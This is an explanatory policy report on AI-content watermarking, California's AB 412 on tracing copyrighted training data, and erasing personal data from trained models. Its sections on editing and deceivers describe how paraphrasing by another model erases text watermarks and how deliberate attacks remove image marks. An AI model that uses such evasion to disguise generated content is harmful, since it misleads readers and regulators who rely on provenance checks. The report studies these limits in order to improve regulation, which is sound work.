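The last column below shows how many marked texts a detector would catch if its cut-off were set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts. The figures assume that 60 per cent of the tokens in a marked text are green on average, and that the tokens are independent of one another.

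| Length in tokens | z at 60% green | Chance that unmarked text scores as high | Marked texts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.41 | 1 in 10 | 16% |
| 200 | 2.83 | 3 in 1,000 | 70% |
| 320 | 3.58 | 2 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 6.32 | Less than 1 in a billion | Almost 100% |

Anthropic marks Claude's text with a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text replaces the two lists with a knockout tournament. Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* gives a toy example in which the key and the preceding words determine a string of ones and zeros for each candidate word, such as 101 for "gray". Software draws candidates according to the model's own probabilities and pairs them off. In each round, it compares one digit; a one beats a zero, and the software breaks ties at random. The winning words therefore have more ones than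 chance would produce, and a detector with the key can recompute the digits and average them over the text. Like the green-list detector, this detector needs neither the model nor the user's prompt. Its statistics differ in detail from the z formula, but its results are also more reliable for longer texts.

Anthropic says the watermark doesn't affect quality, because it changes only the source of the randomness and not which words are plausible. The best evidence comes from Google DeepMind, which served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

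Even a long text may not carry a detectable watermark if the model had little choice of words. For example, only "Mathematica" fits after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so a watermark can't affect which word comes next. Factual passages carry a weaker signal than stories, and computer code generally carries a weaker signal than other text. When Fernandez and colleagues had language models add a watermark while rewording existing documents, detection was strong on books and Wikipedia articles but weak on code, where changing a word can break the program. Leaving source code out of Article 50(2) therefore also spares providers one of the hardest kinds of text to watermark.

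### Rare marks and false alarms

As with the university's essay detector, the reliability of a flag depends on how common marked texts are. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of marked texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. If 5 per cent of texts are marked, about 83 per cent of its flags are correct. If only 1 per cent are marked, then out of 100,000 texts it flags 900 marked ones and 990 unmarked ones, so about 48 per cent of its flags are correct.

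With a watermark, the operator can fix this by raising the cut-off. If the detector wrongly flags only one unmarked text in 10,000 and still catches 90 per cent of marked ones, about 99 per cent of flagged texts are marked, even when only 1 per cent of all texts are. Under the assumptions in the table, this requires about 620 tokens of text instead of 320. The premise that detectors rarely err therefore holds for long passages in which the model had plenty of choice of words, but not for short ones if the detector must also catch most marked texts.

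Real language also departs from the formula because people repeat phrases, and a repeated phrase produces the same green tokens each time, which can raise the score of an unmarked text. Fernandez and colleagues counted each repeated phrase once, tried 50 candidate keys for each method, and kept the key whose scores on unmarked text came closest to the theoretical prediction. They then checked the false positive rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. A regulator can't assume that a provider has taken these steps, although providers are able to.

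False positives also add up when someone doesn't know which company's model might have generated a text. If they run an unmarked text through 20 companies' detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one false positive is 18 per cent.

These calculations would matter if a watermark were used as evidence in court or in a university disciplinary hearing. If only one unmarked text in 1,000 would reach a given score, the accused doesn't necessarily have a one-in-1,000 chance of being innocent, because that chance also depends on how many texts the accuser searched and how common the mark was among them. Even if the match were certain, it would prove only that the model processed the text.

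### Metadata that a screenshot loses

Another kind of mark is provenance metadata, which is signed information attached to a file that records how the file was made. The main standard is C2PA, which camera makers and photo-editing software also use. The software writes a note that an AI system made the picture, computes a short code from the file's contents, and signs both with the company's private key. Anyone can check the signature, and if someone alters the picture afterwards, its contents no longer match the code.

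A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a watermark score, because a file hardly ever carries one by chance. But the signature is in the file's metadata, which is stored separately from the pixels. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that a file can lose its metadata through re-saving, conversion to another format or screenshots, among other ways. A screenshot is a new file that copies only what was on the screen, and a program that doesn't support the standard may save the pixels without the metadata. People do these things with no intent to deceive, so the premise that marks survive ordinary use is false for metadata alone.

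### What survives editing

A watermark inside the content should last longer, though the evidence for text is mixed. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) generated answers to five prompts with an open Google model and marked them with SynthID-Text. A second model then paraphrased and summarised each answer. The detector recognised four of the five originals but none of the paraphrases or summaries.

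The test was very small, and ten failures in a row are still compatible with a survival rate of up to 26 per cent. The signal was also weak from the start. The cut-off was 0.52, the five originals scored between 0.505 and 0.527, and the one that the detector missed scored lower than its summary. Longer answers or a better-tuned detector might have given better results. Still, the direction of the result is expected in theory, because a thorough paraphrase replaces most of the word choices that carry the watermark.

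Lighter editing weakens the watermark without destroying it. If it lowers the share of green tokens from 60 to 55 per cent, the z-score at 200 tokens falls from 2.83 to 1.41, and a text must be four times as long to reach the original score. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes its watermark and adds that one may then doubt whether the text is still AI-generated. That doubt is reasonable if a person rewrites every sentence, but text rewritten by another model is still AI-generated.

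Image watermarks can survive heavy editing. In 2023, Pierre Fernandez and colleagues reported that their Stable Signature method identified more than 90 per cent of marked images cropped to a tenth of their content, with fewer than one false alarm in a million. But in the same year, Xuandong Zhao and colleagues reported a deliberate attack that removed more than 90 per cent of the marks of one well-known scheme. For images, the premise about ordinary use can therefore hold where a watermark backs up the metadata. The evidence is much less favourable for attacks, which the Commission's definition of robustness also covers.

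Nemecek and colleagues object mainly to the lack of standards. Neither the AI Act nor California's comparable law sets a numerical standard for robustness, and researchers have no shared way to measure it, so a company can install a weak watermark and claim to comply. Companies also have reasons to prefer a weak one. They get credit for announcing any watermark, and a strong one that outsiders can test costs more and may drive users to competitors that don't mark their output. The researchers propose a shared set of edits for testing watermarks, a public registry of each system's results, independent auditors and penalties. Auditors would submit texts and see only the detector's answers, since anyone who knows how the detector works can use that knowledge to forge or evade marks.

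### The code of practice

Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) translated Article 50(2) into engineering terms in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. They worked as independent experts in a process run by the European Commission's AI Office, and the Commission published the code on 10 June. As with the code for general-purpose models, companies that sign can use it to demonstrate compliance, while others must convince national authorities that their own measures are adequate. The Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

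The code is based on the premise that no single technique currently has all four qualities for most content, so it requires two layers of marking, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, for audio, images, video and text in files such as PDFs. The watermark can survive a screenshot that removes the metadata. The metadata gives a clear answer, while the watermark gives only a probability.

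Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer that a user pastes into an email, can't carry metadata and needs only the watermark. "Very short text" needs no mark at all. A watermark is compulsory above 200 tokens, although according to the code it may be less reliable in such text than in very long text. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) takes the threshold to mean that anything under 200 tokens is exempt.

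The exemption for short texts makes technical sense, because at 50 tokens the detector in the table misses five out of six marked texts. But a 280-character social media post is only about 70 tokens, so the exemption covers much of what people might want to check, including fake reviews and invented eyewitness reports. Logging could help, because a provider that keeps its outputs can look up even a short text. However, it also means storing what users generate, and under the code, logging is optional and not enough by itself.

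The code's robustness requirements go beyond what the evidence supports. Signatories must ensure that marks withstand typical processing, and the examples for text include paraphrasing and repeated translation. This requirement also applies only "to the extent technically feasible", so it may require very little. The code sets no maximum error rate. Signatories must demonstrate "low error rates" but may test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Two companies can therefore both report compliance with figures that nobody can compare, much as Nemecek and colleagues had warned a year earlier.

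Signatories must offer detectors free of charge, with a limited exception for smaller providers that face heavy use. The public must have access to detectors for content it may see. But for free-form text, companies may restrict the detector to verified users such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools, because its results may be misleading. This restriction prevents some false accusations, but it also means that an ordinary person who receives a suspicious letter can't use the detector to check it.

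Even a public detector reveals that content is AI-generated only to people who think to use it. Article 50 requires that people receive this information by the time they are first exposed to the content. The European Commission interprets first exposure as the moment when a person wants to verify the content and opens the detector. A platform that reads the mark can add a visible label for readers who would not think to check.

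The person checking may also have to try many detectors. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, describes fact-checkers uploading an image to each AI company's system in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, either through a common access method, a public signpost in the content that names the right detector, a joint detector, or a comparable method. Freshfields notes that the second draft required a publicly readable watermark in audio, images and video, but the final text made this one option among several. A signpost would also reduce the false alarms that come from trying 20 detectors.

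The code has one feature that would help a court, a signed record of a result that users can download. The record includes a time, an identifier for the detector and a value computed from the tested content. It establishes which text somebody tested and when, but not how much the result proves.

### Claude's watermark

Article 50(2) applied at once to systems launched from 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. On 12 August, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported that Anthropic would mark text from its new models, while OpenAI was focusing mainly on images and audio.

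Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region, so a European rule has changed what users in other countries receive. The company's list of marked models now includes many from before August. Text from six of these older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

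Anthropic acknowledges that a detected mark means only that Claude may have processed the text, not that Claude wrote it. A missing mark doesn't rule out Claude's involvement, since the passage may be too short, or someone may have edited it heavily, translated it or mixed it with other writing. For now, the text detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, media and researchers, and for some businesses that must check their own output. Anyone can use Anthropic's free tool for checking file metadata.

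### Human writing that carries a mark

Article 50(2) exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied. The European Commission gives grammar correction and translation as examples, while summaries and substantial rewriting must be marked. In August, Stan (2026) objected in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* that Claude's watermark ignores this distinction. Anthropic applies the watermark inside the model, where software can't distinguish writing a full draft from correcting a comma. Meanwhile, a publisher can print an AI-written article without a visible label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

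Anthropic replies that the watermark attaches only to words that Claude chooses. When Claude proofreads, it mostly copies existing words, which gives it no choices to watermark. The green-list formula supports this. If Claude changes 30 tokens of a 1,000-token essay and 60 per cent of the new ones are green, the essay has about three extra green tokens and a z-score of 0.2, too low for any detector to flag. If Claude rewrites half the essay, the z-score is about 3.2, and most detectors would flag it.

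The reply holds for changes to commas but not for translation. Anthropic confirms that Claude's translations carry the watermark, since Claude chooses every word. The Commission, however, lists translation among the exempt uses. A novelist who has a book translated, or a press office that has a statement translated into English, may therefore get marked text even though all the ideas in it are human.

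The law exempts some text from the marking duty but doesn't forbid marking it. Switching the watermark off for exempt tasks wouldn't be easy, because users could then describe other work as proofreading. The harm comes when readers take the mark to mean that a machine wrote the text. A detector report that "Claude may have processed this" is accurate, but it doesn't support a teacher's conclusion that the student cheated.

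### People who avoid the mark

Paul Friedl's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) criticises the idea behind Article 50(2) more than its details. Friedl argues that the provision treats detection as one technical problem with one fix, although deepfakes, scams and content moderation are different problems that need different responses. The duty also falls almost entirely on AI providers, although detection requires platforms, researchers and public authorities to take part too.

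People who intend to deceive are the hardest case for marking, because they can strip the marks or use a system that never adds any. Friedl describes a dilemma in which the more widely a company shares its detector, the more easily others can learn to evade it. The code still makes public access to detectors the default for pictures, audio and video, where deceivers have the most to gain.

Friedl would also rely more on forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI generation without needing a mark. The code makes it optional because its drafters didn't consider existing tools mature enough to meet the four requirements. Friedl agrees that these tools are unreliable, but points out that they may be the only remedy when a mark is missing, and that large AI companies are well placed to improve them. More broadly, Friedl proposes a permanent forum, led by a regulator, that companies, platforms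 and researchers would have to join. They would regularly reconsider who gets access to which detector.

Part of this criticism has good answers. When a system generates a picture, its provider can't know whether somebody will use it in a joke or a fraud, so a duty that depended on the use would be hard to perform. A mark that only experts can read does little for the people Article 50 is meant to inform, although public detectors do help deceivers. Much AI content also comes from people who have no reason to hide that they used AI, and marks let platforms label that content cheaply. The code also provides for a voluntary task force of signatories, though this is much weaker than the forum Friedl wants.

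Despite these replies, the premise that deceivers use marked systems is false for anyone with moderate skill and a reason to avoid them. Article 50(2) can therefore help people recognise careless or honest uses of AI, but it gives them no reason to trust content in which a detector finds no mark.

### California, China and India

California's SB 942 requires large providers to put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". This wording is stronger than the EU's but has the same kind of qualifier. However, the law does not cover text, the medium in which marks are weakest.

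China and India rely more on the companies that spread content. Friedl reports that China places marking and labelling duties on platforms and users as well as AI providers, and that India's new rules centre on intermediaries such as social networks. Platforms carry content from every generator, including those that add no marks, so this approach depends less on deceivers choosing a compliant system. But platforms have a greater need to recognise unmarked AI content, and the drafters of the EU code found the tools for this too immature.

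## California's bill on tracing copyrighted works in training data

California's AB 412 concerned the material used to train AI models, whereas the EU's marking duty concerns what models produce. Writers, illustrators and voice actors suspected that AI companies had trained models on their work, but they could usually find out only by suing. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill in February 2025 to give copyright owners a right to be told whether their work had been used. She called it "an incredibly simple Bill" at its first committee hearing, according to a transcript from CalMatters, a Californian news organisation.

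The bill's technical premise was that a developer can tell whether it trained a model on a particular work. Legislators amended the text nine times in 16 months, partly in response to opponents who said that no developer could determine this.

### From a full catalogue to a search on request

The bill's 10 March 2025 version required developers to document every work they had used in training that was registered with the US Copyright Office, along with its owner. If an owner asked, the developer had seven days to send a complete list of that owner's works. *Generative artificial intelligence* (2025), a staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes an industry coalition that called the bill "manifestly impossible". The coalition said a company would have to sort potentially trillions of pieces of data before training, then match them against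 copyright records that software could not read in bulk.

Committee staff looked for a compromise and considered a system like YouTube's Content ID, which compares every new video with works that copyright owners have uploaded. Staff thought such a system would work for most developers, but artists would have to give their work to the companies they suspected of training on it. They therefore suggested that owners send "approximate fingerprints" instead of the works themselves. These are short codes that software computes from a file and that stay similar when the file changes slightly.

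Bauer-Kahan, who also chaired the committee, agreed to the change, and the committee passed the bill 10 to 3. LegiScan's *CA AB412* records that the full Assembly passed it 45 to 16 on 12 May 2025. A Senate hearing was cancelled at her request in July, and in December committees from both houses held a joint hearing at Stanford on AI and copyright.

When the bill came back in May 2026, it still included both the fingerprints and the duty to document works. On 8 June, the Senate's privacy committee removed the documentation duty, so that developers would not have to do anything about a particular work until its owner asked.

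| Text | What the developer had to do | What the owner sent | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2025 | Document every registered work used, and its owner | A written request | 7 days |
| 21 April 2025 | Document known works, make reasonable efforts to find others, and search for fingerprints | Registration numbers and fingerprints | 7 days |
| 28 May 2026 | The same | The same | 30 days |
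| 30 June 2026 | Search its datasets when an owner asks | Registration numbers and other necessary information, but not a copy suitable for training | 30 days |

The privacy committee passed the bill 6 to 2. The Judiciary Committee passed it 12 to 0 on 23 June and gave developers 30 days to correct a violation before an owner could sue. On 3 August the Appropriations Committee placed the bill on its suspense file, a group of bills that may cost the state money and that the committee later decides on together. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026) list AB 412 as held in committee on 13 August. The bill went no further because the two-year session closed at the end of the month. The entry gives no reason, so the outcome is not evidence that senators thought the search impossible.

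### Four meanings of traceability

Tracing copyrighted works covers at least four abilities, which have different requirements and vary widely in how well they work. People on both sides spoke of it as if it were one ability.

| Meaning | Question | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Records of collection | Where did the developer get its data? | Logs made at the time |
| Matching | Is a copy of this work in the stored dataset? | The dataset, and the work or its fingerprint |
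| Membership inference | Did the developer train this model on this work? | Access to the model |
| Output attribution | Did this work cause this output? | The model, the dataset and a lot of computation |

At the June hearing, Senator Jerry McNerney distinguished between asking a model where something came from and asking its developer what went into it. Bauer-Kahan confirmed that the bill required only the second, according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026). AB 412 therefore relied on records and matching, the two easier abilities.

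### Records of what a developer collected

A crawler, the program that downloads web pages for a dataset, can log the address and date of each page with almost no extra work. The log shows which sites a company copied but seldom which works, since the pictures on one page may belong to several people.

The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out both sides' technical arguments. The Transparency Coalition, a supporter, wrote that documenting the works would be "a simple side effect" of ordinary data engineering. That is true for sources but not for registered works and their owners, because a web page normally carries no registration number. Tim Friedlander of the National Association of Voice Actors told senators that aerospace companies track billions of parts. But manufacturers put serial numbers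 on those parts, which most pictures and posts on the web don't have.

Books are easier to match to copyright records because most published books have standard identification numbers. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites, and its $1.5 billion settlement with authors covers nearly 500,000 works. The parties could list those works by comparing the identification numbers with registration records. So a company with enough time and money can match a large collection to copyright records in at least one well-catalogued medium.

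The committee's analysis quotes a 2023 investigation which found that many companies did not document their training data, even internally, because they feared what they might find.

### How fingerprints match a work

Ordinary software for finding duplicate files gives each file a single code, like the one in C2PA metadata, so it finds only exact copies. An approximate fingerprint instead consists of many small numbers. For text, software can take every run of five consecutive words in a document, turn each run into a number and keep a sample of the numbers. Documents that share many numbers probably share text.

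A 1,000-word article has 996 runs of five consecutive words. If an editor changes 20 scattered words, at most 100 runs change. If all 100 change, the two versions share 896 of the 1,096 different runs they contain between them, or about 82 per cent. Unrelated articles share almost none. For pictures, software can shrink each image to a small grid and record which squares are brighter than their neighbours. This record stays nearly the same when the image is resized or saved in another file format, but cropping changes it because everything moves on the grid.

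Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who makes tools that protect artists' work from AI training, supplied most of the technical case for the bill. He told the Assembly committee that the method dates from 1993, needs one light pass through the data and can extend to audio and video. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models supports this for text, since it describes running a similar fingerprint method across the whole dataset to remove near-duplicates. Bauer-Kahan recalled a live demonstration at Stanford in which a non-profit searched public training datasets for pictures, including some of the legislators, and got answers at once. The demonstration showed that image searches can be fast, but a few successful searches are not enough to estimate how often the method errs.

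The final text, the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), required developers to do more than find near-duplicates. They had to search for exact or substantially similar copies, "including through the use of approximate content fingerprints or functionally equivalent technical measures". The search had to work despite cropping, excerpting and any other change that preserved the "expressive meaning".

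Excerpts are hard to find with a small fingerprint. A 200-word passage has 196 runs of five words and a 100,000-word novel has 99,996, so a passage copied from the novel overlaps with only 0.2 per cent of it, which looks like no match. Software can instead check what share of the passage appears in the novel. But if the novel's fingerprint keeps only one run in a hundred, it will contain on average about two of the passage's 196 runs, and about one time in seven it will contain none. A larger fingerprint fixes this but reveals more of the novel to the company that receives it.

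A translation arguably keeps a work's expressive meaning but changes every word, so a fingerprint made from runs of words can't find it. The premise about matching is therefore true for near-complete copies of text and, with more errors, for excerpts and altered pictures. It is not true for the full range of material the bill would cover on its broadest reading.

### Searching a billion documents

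Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said at the June hearing that a fingerprint has to identify one work yet still match altered versions of it, and that these goals conflict. Zhao had described the same trade-off in a letter to the Assembly, but as one that developers could adjust. Neither mentioned an error rate at the hearing, although error rates matter a great deal at this scale.

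Suppose a dataset has a billion documents and the search wrongly matches an unrelated document once in ten million comparisons. Each work searched for then produces

1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 100 false matches

If the dataset contains three copies of the work, only 3 of the 103 matches are correct. If it contains none, the developer still finds about 100 false matches. A developer that relied on this search alone would tell almost every owner that it had used every work they asked about.

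A second, slower check on those candidates removes most of the errors. If it wrongly accepts one unrelated document in 10,000, the expected number of false matches falls to

100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01 per work

About one work in a hundred now gets a false match, and where three real copies exist, 99.7 per cent of the remaining matches are correct. The bill did not limit how many works one request could cover, so a photo agency could ask about a million pictures, and it would still get about 10,000 false matches.

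The multiplication optimistically assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two anthologies that print the same out-of-copyright poems will appear similar under any method that compares their words. If the second check passes one in a hundred of the documents that the first wrongly matched, an average of one false match per work remains, and about 63 per cent of works that the developer never used get a false answer. The best second check is to compare the work directly with the candidate document, which requires a copy of the work.

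### A registration number is not a copy

Under the final text, owners identified their works by registration number. The number leads to a catalogue entry with details such as the title, claimant and date, but software can't compute a fingerprint of a painting from its title. Sometimes the entry barely identifies the work. *A.B. 412* (2026), a letter from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that photographers and newspapers can register works in groups with little information about each item. EFF's Joe Mullin added in Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) that a software company can register code without revealing it publicly.

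Owners did not have to send the developer a copy of their work "in a form suitable for training". This sensibly protected owners trying to find out whether a company had already trained on their work without asking. But a copy good enough for a careful comparison is usually good enough for training too, so the developer could not count on getting one from the owner.

Earlier versions of the bill specified how a developer would learn what a copyrighted work looked like. Under the 21 April text of the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2025), developers had to publish what an owner needed to make a compatible fingerprint, and owners would send the fingerprint with the registration number. The June 2026 amendments cut these provisions as part of removing what the privacy committee called "prescriptive technical language". The shorter bill was easier to defend, but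 it no longer specified how developers would get this information.

Developers could have complied with the bill. It let them request additional information that was reasonably necessary, which probably includes a fingerprint. They could also buy a published book, or show the owner the matching passages and ask whether they came from the work. But each developer could choose its own fingerprint format, so an illustrator might have needed different software for each company.

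### Inferring use from the finished model

If developers could not or would not search their data, an outsider might try to examine the model instead, using membership inference. This method works because a model tends to predict text it was trained on slightly better than similar text it was not. A tester measures how well the model predicts a passage, often compares the result with other models' predictions, and infers that the developer used the passage if the score is high enough.

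With large language models, the difference in scores between passages used in training and other passages is usually too small to tell them apart reliably. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested several methods on models whose training data was public, and found that they barely beat guessing in most settings. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested a stronger method under better conditions by training their own comparison models with up to a billion parameters. In realistic settings, the chance that a passage from the training data scored higher than one from outside it stayed below 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width,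 a test that reaches 70 per cent on this measure and wrongly flags 1 per cent of unused passages catches only about 6 per cent of the used ones.

Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr argued in a 2024 paper that such tests cannot prove use even when they seem to succeed. Measuring how often a test wrongly flags a work would require trying it on the same model trained without that work, and no such model exists. They recommend stronger evidence, such as getting the model to reproduce a long passage or planting random text before the developer collects the data.

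Some famous books can be traced by getting a model to reproduce them. In early 2026, Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang reported in *Extracting books from production language models* that they had got Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to output whole books almost word for word. Such output is convincing evidence that the book, or long quotations from it, was in the training data. But models memorise mostly text that appears many times in their data, and most of the people who testified for AB 412 don't have work that is so widely copied. A model's failure to reproduce an obscure illustrator's portfolio or a short story is therefore almost no evidence that the developer didn't use it.

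Under AB 412, a developer could have searched its training data without membership inference, but a copyright owner would have needed it to check the result. An owner who received an empty list would have had no practical way, short of suing, to tell an honest search from a careless one.

### Connecting an output to a work

Closing the June hearing, Bauer-Kahan said that if a model produced something that looked just like an artist's work, the bill would let the artist know "that's because the model was trained on their art". Establishing this is harder than finding the art in the dataset, which does not rule out other causes. The model may have picked up the style from imitators, or the prompt may have described the picture in detail.

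Researchers define a work's influence by a comparison:

influence = ln p(output, trained on everything) − ln p(output, trained without the work)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the output. Measuring this directly requires retraining the model for every work in question. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, which is less than one hundred-millionth of the training data for Llama 3.1 405B. Its effect on most outputs would therefore be smaller than the random variation between two training runs.

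Influence functions use the model's internal calculations to approximate how leaving out a document would have changed it, which takes less computation than retraining the model without that document. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal, Bolukbasi and colleagues applied a related method to a model with 8 billion parameters and over 160 billion tokens of training text. The method was better than ordinary text search at finding passages that affected the model's answers, but text search was better at finding passages that stated the fact in question. The documents that shaped an answer can therefore be different from the ones that resemble it.

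The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace (2025) searches trillions of training tokens within seconds for exact phrases from a model's answer. It works because the institute publishes its data. It finds training text that shares wording with the answer, but doesn't show which text caused the model to produce it.

Copyright law makes the gap less serious than it sounds. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that an owner who lacks direct proof of copying must show that the alleged copier had access to the work and provide substantial evidence of copying. A match in the dataset is good evidence of access, so AB 412 could have helped an artist decide whether to sue even if the artist had not traced any output to its cause.

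### Which objections the amendments answered

In its letter, EFF called the bill "effectively impossible" to comply with, and it was largely right about the 28 May version it addressed. Developers would have had to identify registered works among billions of unlabelled files, and a work could be registered after they had searched. The bill required only "reasonable efforts", so compliance was not strictly impossible, but it was unclear what effort would be reasonable. The privacy committee dropped the duty a week later. Under the amended bill, owners would supply their own registration numbers, so developers would no longer need a machine-readable list of every copyrighted work.

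The amendments also reduced the burden on small developers. They limited the bill to models in foreseeable commercial use, which exempted many hobbyists. The founder of Beatmatch, a three-person company whose app recommends music, testified that the bill would make the company document every song its users played. The amendments removed that duty the same day. The bill probably never applied to the app, because it covered only AI that generates content. The Assembly's analysis had used Netflix recommendations as an example of AI that does not.

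Opponents had a stronger argument about ownership. An owner had to prove their identity, but a registration may not name the current owner, so a developer might answer the wrong person. This would usually do little harm, because the answer was only a list of works.

The amendments did not settle the objections to matching. The industry coalition pointed out that developers filter and reformat data before training and set some of it aside for testing. A match in stored data therefore doesn't prove that the model trained on the work. Anthropic, for example, never used some of the books in its pirated library for training. The test in the May text was only whether a work was "likely to be present" in the dataset. The final text changed this to whether the developer had "used" the work, which a fingerprint match doesn't prove.

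Removing the documentation duty also created a gap. Developers had to search the datasets they "maintained", but they had to keep only the requests they received, not the data. A company that deleted a dataset after training could truthfully report that it had found nothing. Models trained entirely on free public datasets were exempt, presumably because copyright owners could search those themselves. One such dataset, Common Crawl, contains billions of web pages, and few illustrators could search it for copies of their drawings.

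Committee review caught the bill's largest problem but missed the ones its solution introduced. When the privacy committee voted, its members had a description of the amendments that did not mention the detailed search standard, which appeared in the text three days later. The Judiciary Committee's staff then left technical feasibility to the privacy committee and concentrated on whether federal copyright law overrides the bill. So neither committee examined how a developer would run the required search from a registration number.

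The sponsors were nevertheless more accurate about the final bill than opponents who continued to call it unworkable. A developer that kept its training data could have built an index of fingerprints, asked copyright owners for fingerprints of their works, and rechecked any matches. A better bill would have restored the owner-made fingerprint in a common format, required developers to keep the data or an index of it, and had them report a "likely match" with a known error rate.

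### Laws that ask for a summary

California already has a training data law with a weaker premise. AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets used to build a generative system, including whether they contain data protected by copyright, trademark or patent. Its author, Jacqui Irwin, told the Stanford hearing that copyright was in the bill at first but proved "so incredibly complex", according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025).

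A developer can write such a summary if it knows roughly where its data came from, without finding any particular work. A developer that trained on the open web can safely say that its data includes copyrighted material, because copyright exists from the moment somebody creates a work. That answer is of little use to an individual owner, because it doesn't show whether their work was used.

The EU also doesn't require a list of works, but it asks for more detail. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, providers name the large public datasets they used, describe their crawlers and list the top 10 per cent of the domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

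The list of websites relies on records of collection and needs no fingerprints. A news publisher will probably find its site on the list, but an illustrator with a small website probably won't. An illustrator who posts on a large art platform will see the platform's name but won't learn whether the crawler took their pictures. Website operators can check part of the list because their server logs record visits from crawlers that identify themselves.

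## The right to have personal data deleted from a trained model

Privacy law lets people demand that a company delete information about them. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person to "the erasure of personal data concerning him or her without undue delay" on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. The company normally has a month to respond. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) it has 45 days, which it can extend to 90. These deadlines suit a database, where an engineer can find a record and delete it.

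For a trained model, the right depends on two technical premises, that the model contains data about an identifiable person and that engineers can remove that data. If a model contains no personal data, the right applies only to the training files and the answers of any chatbot built on the model. If the model contains personal data that engineers cannot remove, the developer can comply only by retraining or deleting the model. A regulator therefore has to decide how to handle removal only if it accepts that models contain personal data.

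### How a model reproduces text without a record of it

Training adjusts a language model's parameters to make each next token in the training text slightly more likely. If a passage appears often enough in that text, each of its tokens becomes nearly certain given the ones before it. The model can then write out the whole passage, even though it contains no file with the text.

Suppose a model gives each digit of someone's nine-digit social insurance number a probability of 0.99, given the person's name and the preceding digits. The chance that it writes the whole number correctly is 0.99⁹, or about 91 per cent. Random guessing would succeed once in a billion attempts. The model has retained information about that person, even though nobody can identify the parameters that hold it.

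Models don't keep most of their training text word for word. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 38 tokens per parameter. At 16 bits per parameter, the model has less than half a bit of storage per token, far too little to keep all the text verbatim.

### Whether a model contains personal data

In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information argues that language models store no personal data. The commissioner gives the example of the name Mia Müller, which a typical model splits into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model holds only such fragments and the statistical relations between them. According to the commissioner, none of these refers to a particular person in the way a vehicle identification number refers to a particular car. On this view, people can demand erasure from a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but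 not from the model.

The commissioner knew that researchers had extracted personal details from models, but replied that a match with the training data may be a coincidence. EU law also counts a means of identification only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate effort, and extraction attacks take expertise, time and access to the training data for comparison.

The argument from fragments is too broad, because it would also apply to an ordinary text file, which stores a name as separate characters. Coincidence can't explain why a model outputs a correct nine-digit number. The argument from effort is better, but the effort needed to extract data varies between models and falls as attacks improve. The commissioner's paper mentions a 2023 attack whose queries cost only $200, though the commissioner objects that this figure leaves out the researchers' time and skill.

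Five months later the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, rejected the general claim that models are anonymous. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data about any person, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. National regulators decide this case by case, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data. The developer has to supply the evidence. The Board can overrule a national regulator that doesn't follow its opinion.

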